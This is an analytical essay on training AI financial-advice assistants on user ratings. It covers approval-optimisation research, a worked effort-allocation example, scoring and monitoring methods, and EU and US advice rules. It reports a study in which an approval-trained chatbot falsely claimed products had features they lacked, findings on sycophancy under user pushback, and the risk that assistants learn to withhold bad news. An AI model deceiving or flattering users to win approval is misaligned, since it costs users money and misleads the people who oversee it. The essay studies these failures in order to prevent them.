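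Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case closer to financial advice, in which a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see the full specifications. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the feature the customer needed scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily but the average score fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had a screen resolution that neither had.

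The researchers then showed the simulated customers the likely result of the purchase before asking for a rating. Training the chatbot on these later ratings improved both satisfaction and the value of the purchases, and it also did better in a study with human participants. A fund's cost emerges more slowly than a television's resolution, which is obvious once somebody looks for it, but a developer could simulate thirty years of fees and show raters the total. The ratings would then be only as good as the simulation. If a firm assumed its own funds would beat the market, it would train its assistant to recommend them.

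Assistants that know about their users may be more likely to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Financial assistants need such information because they cannot judge a portfolio without knowing the owner's age and debts. Developers therefore need to test them both with and without the user's details.

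### Why maximising a rating can remove accuracy

Here is a hypothetical example. A developer has four units of effort to divide between making an assistant accurate and making it warm. Users rate the assistant out of 5, and the rating is

rating = 3 + 0.3a + 0.5w

where a is the effort spent on accuracy, w is the effort spent on warmth, and a + w = 4. Suppose each unit of accuracy also saves the average user $500 a year in costs, and warmth saves nothing.

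| Effort on accuracy | Effort on warmth | Rating | Yearly saving per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4.2 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.4 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.6 | $1,000 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.0 | $0 |

Users in this example reward accuracy, so a researcher who compared two equally warm assistants would find the more accurate one rated higher. But moving a unit of effort from accuracy to warmth always raises the rating by 0.2 points, so a developer who cares only about the rating puts no effort into accuracy.

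Holmström and Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks and pays well for those, the employee neglects the rest. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may neglect skills that the test does not cover. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than strong incentives for only the measurable tasks. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to leave user ratings out of its training on financial questions and use them only to monitor it.

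The result is less extreme if each extra unit of effort raises the rating by less than the one before. If the rating instead depends on 0.3 ln(a) + 0.5 ln(w), where ln is the natural logarithm, the developer puts 37.5% of the effort into accuracy, which is still less than users would want if they could see the savings.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making answers warmer were to preserve every factual detail. Warmth and accuracy competed in this training, though they need not, since a sentence can be both kind and correct.

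Adding an accuracy score to the rating may not produce a balance either. In the first version of the example, a bonus of less than 0.2 points per unit of accuracy changes nothing, and a larger one moves all the effort to accuracy, which could produce an assistant nobody wants to use. A minimum standard is more predictable. If the developer requires at least three units of accuracy, the rating falls to 4.4 and the user keeps $1,500 of the $2,000.

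### Other ways to score advice

Judging an assistant by its users' returns instead of their approval could take decades, even for a firm with millions of users. Averaging across users removes only part of the luck, because they invest in the same markets and often in the same funds. Suppose the yearly gap between each user's portfolio and a cheap benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the 100-year calculation, and that the correlation between any two users' gaps is 0.5. Even with millions of users, the average gap still has a standard deviation of 5 × √0.5, or about 3.5 points, and the firm would need about 50 years to detect a cost of 1 point a year. If it trained the assistant on returns over shorter periods, it would reward the assistant for recommending whatever had just risen.

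A firm could instead score each recommendation for cost and diversification when the assistant makes it. Schoar has argued for judging human advisers in this way, and the measure of return loss in the study of Mezzi's customers could form part of the score. The firm would not have to wait for investment results, and luck would not affect the score, but the score would cover only the investment. For example, a user might have $5,000 in savings and owe the same amount on a credit card at 20% interest. An assistant that recommended a low-cost, diversified fund expected to earn 6% would get full marks, but the user would be about $700 a year worse off than if they had paid off the card. Experts would have to add rules for debts, emergency savings and tax, and an assistant could still learn to satisfy the rules without helping the user.

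Software can reject some bad recommendations automatically. Greubel and colleagues, who ran the Bayreuth fund experiment, give a general formula for when one of two funds that track the same index is dominated. Fund A charges a fixed sum β_A on each contribution and a share α_A of the final balance, and fund B charges β_B and α_B. If fund A has the lower fixed charge and the higher percentage, it is better whenever the contribution is below

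[β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B)

A program could run this check on every recommendation and replace the worse fund before the user saw it. It would need the fees of all the available funds, and it would catch few of the recommendations that cost clients money, because most of the expensive products are not dominated. A provider could also avoid the check by making its fund track a slightly different index.

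Expert review of a sample of conversations follows the method ASIC used on human advice. OpenAI has said it will give more weight to its expert testers. Experts can notice that an assistant failed to ask about debt, which a formula for fees would not detect. But a sample can miss rare harm. If an assistant misleads 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no misled users. Experts employed by the firm may also be lenient, as ASIC found when it examined advice that had already passed an internal check.

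AI graders can read every conversation, but when harmful conversations are rare, most of the graders' warnings can be false. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. If a similar grader were wrong 8% of the time on harmful and harmless conversations alike, and 200 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag 184 harmful conversations and 784 harmless ones, so about four in five warnings would be false. It would still be useful for choosing which conversations experts read, since 19% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, compared with 2% of all conversations.

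Greubel and colleagues suggest treating unusually low satisfaction as a warning sign. This is a better use of ratings than maximising them, and OpenAI has also found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Low ratings reveal faults that users can see, such as a wrong sum or an answer to a different question. They miss poor advice when users are happy with it, as most were in ASIC's tests, and they can also result from bad news, such as being told that one cannot afford to retire. Training an assistant to avoid low ratings would teach it to withhold bad news, so experts should read the conversation before anyone decides that the assistant was at fault. They should also read some conversations that users rated highly.

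No single measure is good enough to maximise, but a developer could combine several as minimum standards. The developer could discard recommendations that fail the checks on cost, diversification and dominated products, then use approval to choose among the rest. Warmth would then affect how the assistant explains its advice much more than what it recommends.

### Calm and staying invested

A defender of approval could reply that these checks miss what clients value most. Under the peace-of-mind theory, reassurance is itself a benefit, and only the client can report it. Reassurance can also save money. If shares fall by 30% and an investor with $100,000 in shares sells everything, then stays in cash while the market recovers, the mistake costs $30,000, as much as an extra fee of $1,000 a year for 30 years. An assistant that users trust enough to consult in a crash could be worth more than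 a slightly cheaper one that they ignore.

This is a good reason to consider approval, but a weak reason to maximise it. A firm can measure whether users stay invested by counting how many sell after the market falls. Calm is harder to measure, but the firm could ask users how they feel after showing them what they pay and what a cheap fund would have cost, so that their answers depend less on false beliefs about cost.

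Training on approval may also make an assistant less likely to disagree when the user most needs it to. An investor who wants to sell everything in a crash will probably push back against advice to wait. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for users' well-being, warns that emotional support can turn into endorsement when raters reward affirmation. An assistant can acknowledge that a loss is frightening and still advise against selling, but a user who rates that answer while panicking may not reward it.

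### Rules for advice given by software

Regulators in the European Union and the United States generally apply the same conduct rules to a firm whether a person or a program gives the advice. The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, covers personal recommendations about particular investments. The firm must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and risk tolerance, and must recommend only what is suitable. Under a regulation that supplements this law, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. Firms must also consider whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. This duty resembles a check for dominated products, though it leaves the firm more discretion. The EU's AI Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

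In the United States, a registered investment adviser that works through software owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as any other. In 2017, SEC staff advised such firms to explain the limits of their programs, ask clients enough questions and test the software. A broker whose program recommends an investment to a retail customer must meet Regulation Best Interest, and FINRA told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest that arise when they use predictive technology with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

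Under both systems, a firm cannot defend an unsuitable recommendation by showing that the client was pleased with it. Banks and brokers therefore have a legal reason to check their assistants' advice using measures other than user ratings.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. US law defines an investment adviser as someone paid to advise others about securities as a business, and excludes publishers of general commentary. MiFID II applies to firms that provide investment services professionally. A chatbot sold by monthly subscription for help with everything from recipes to pensions fits neither description neatly, even when it recommends a fund to a particular user. The same model's recommendations could therefore be subject to a full duty of suitability in a bank's app, while their legal status on the developer's own website remains uncertain.
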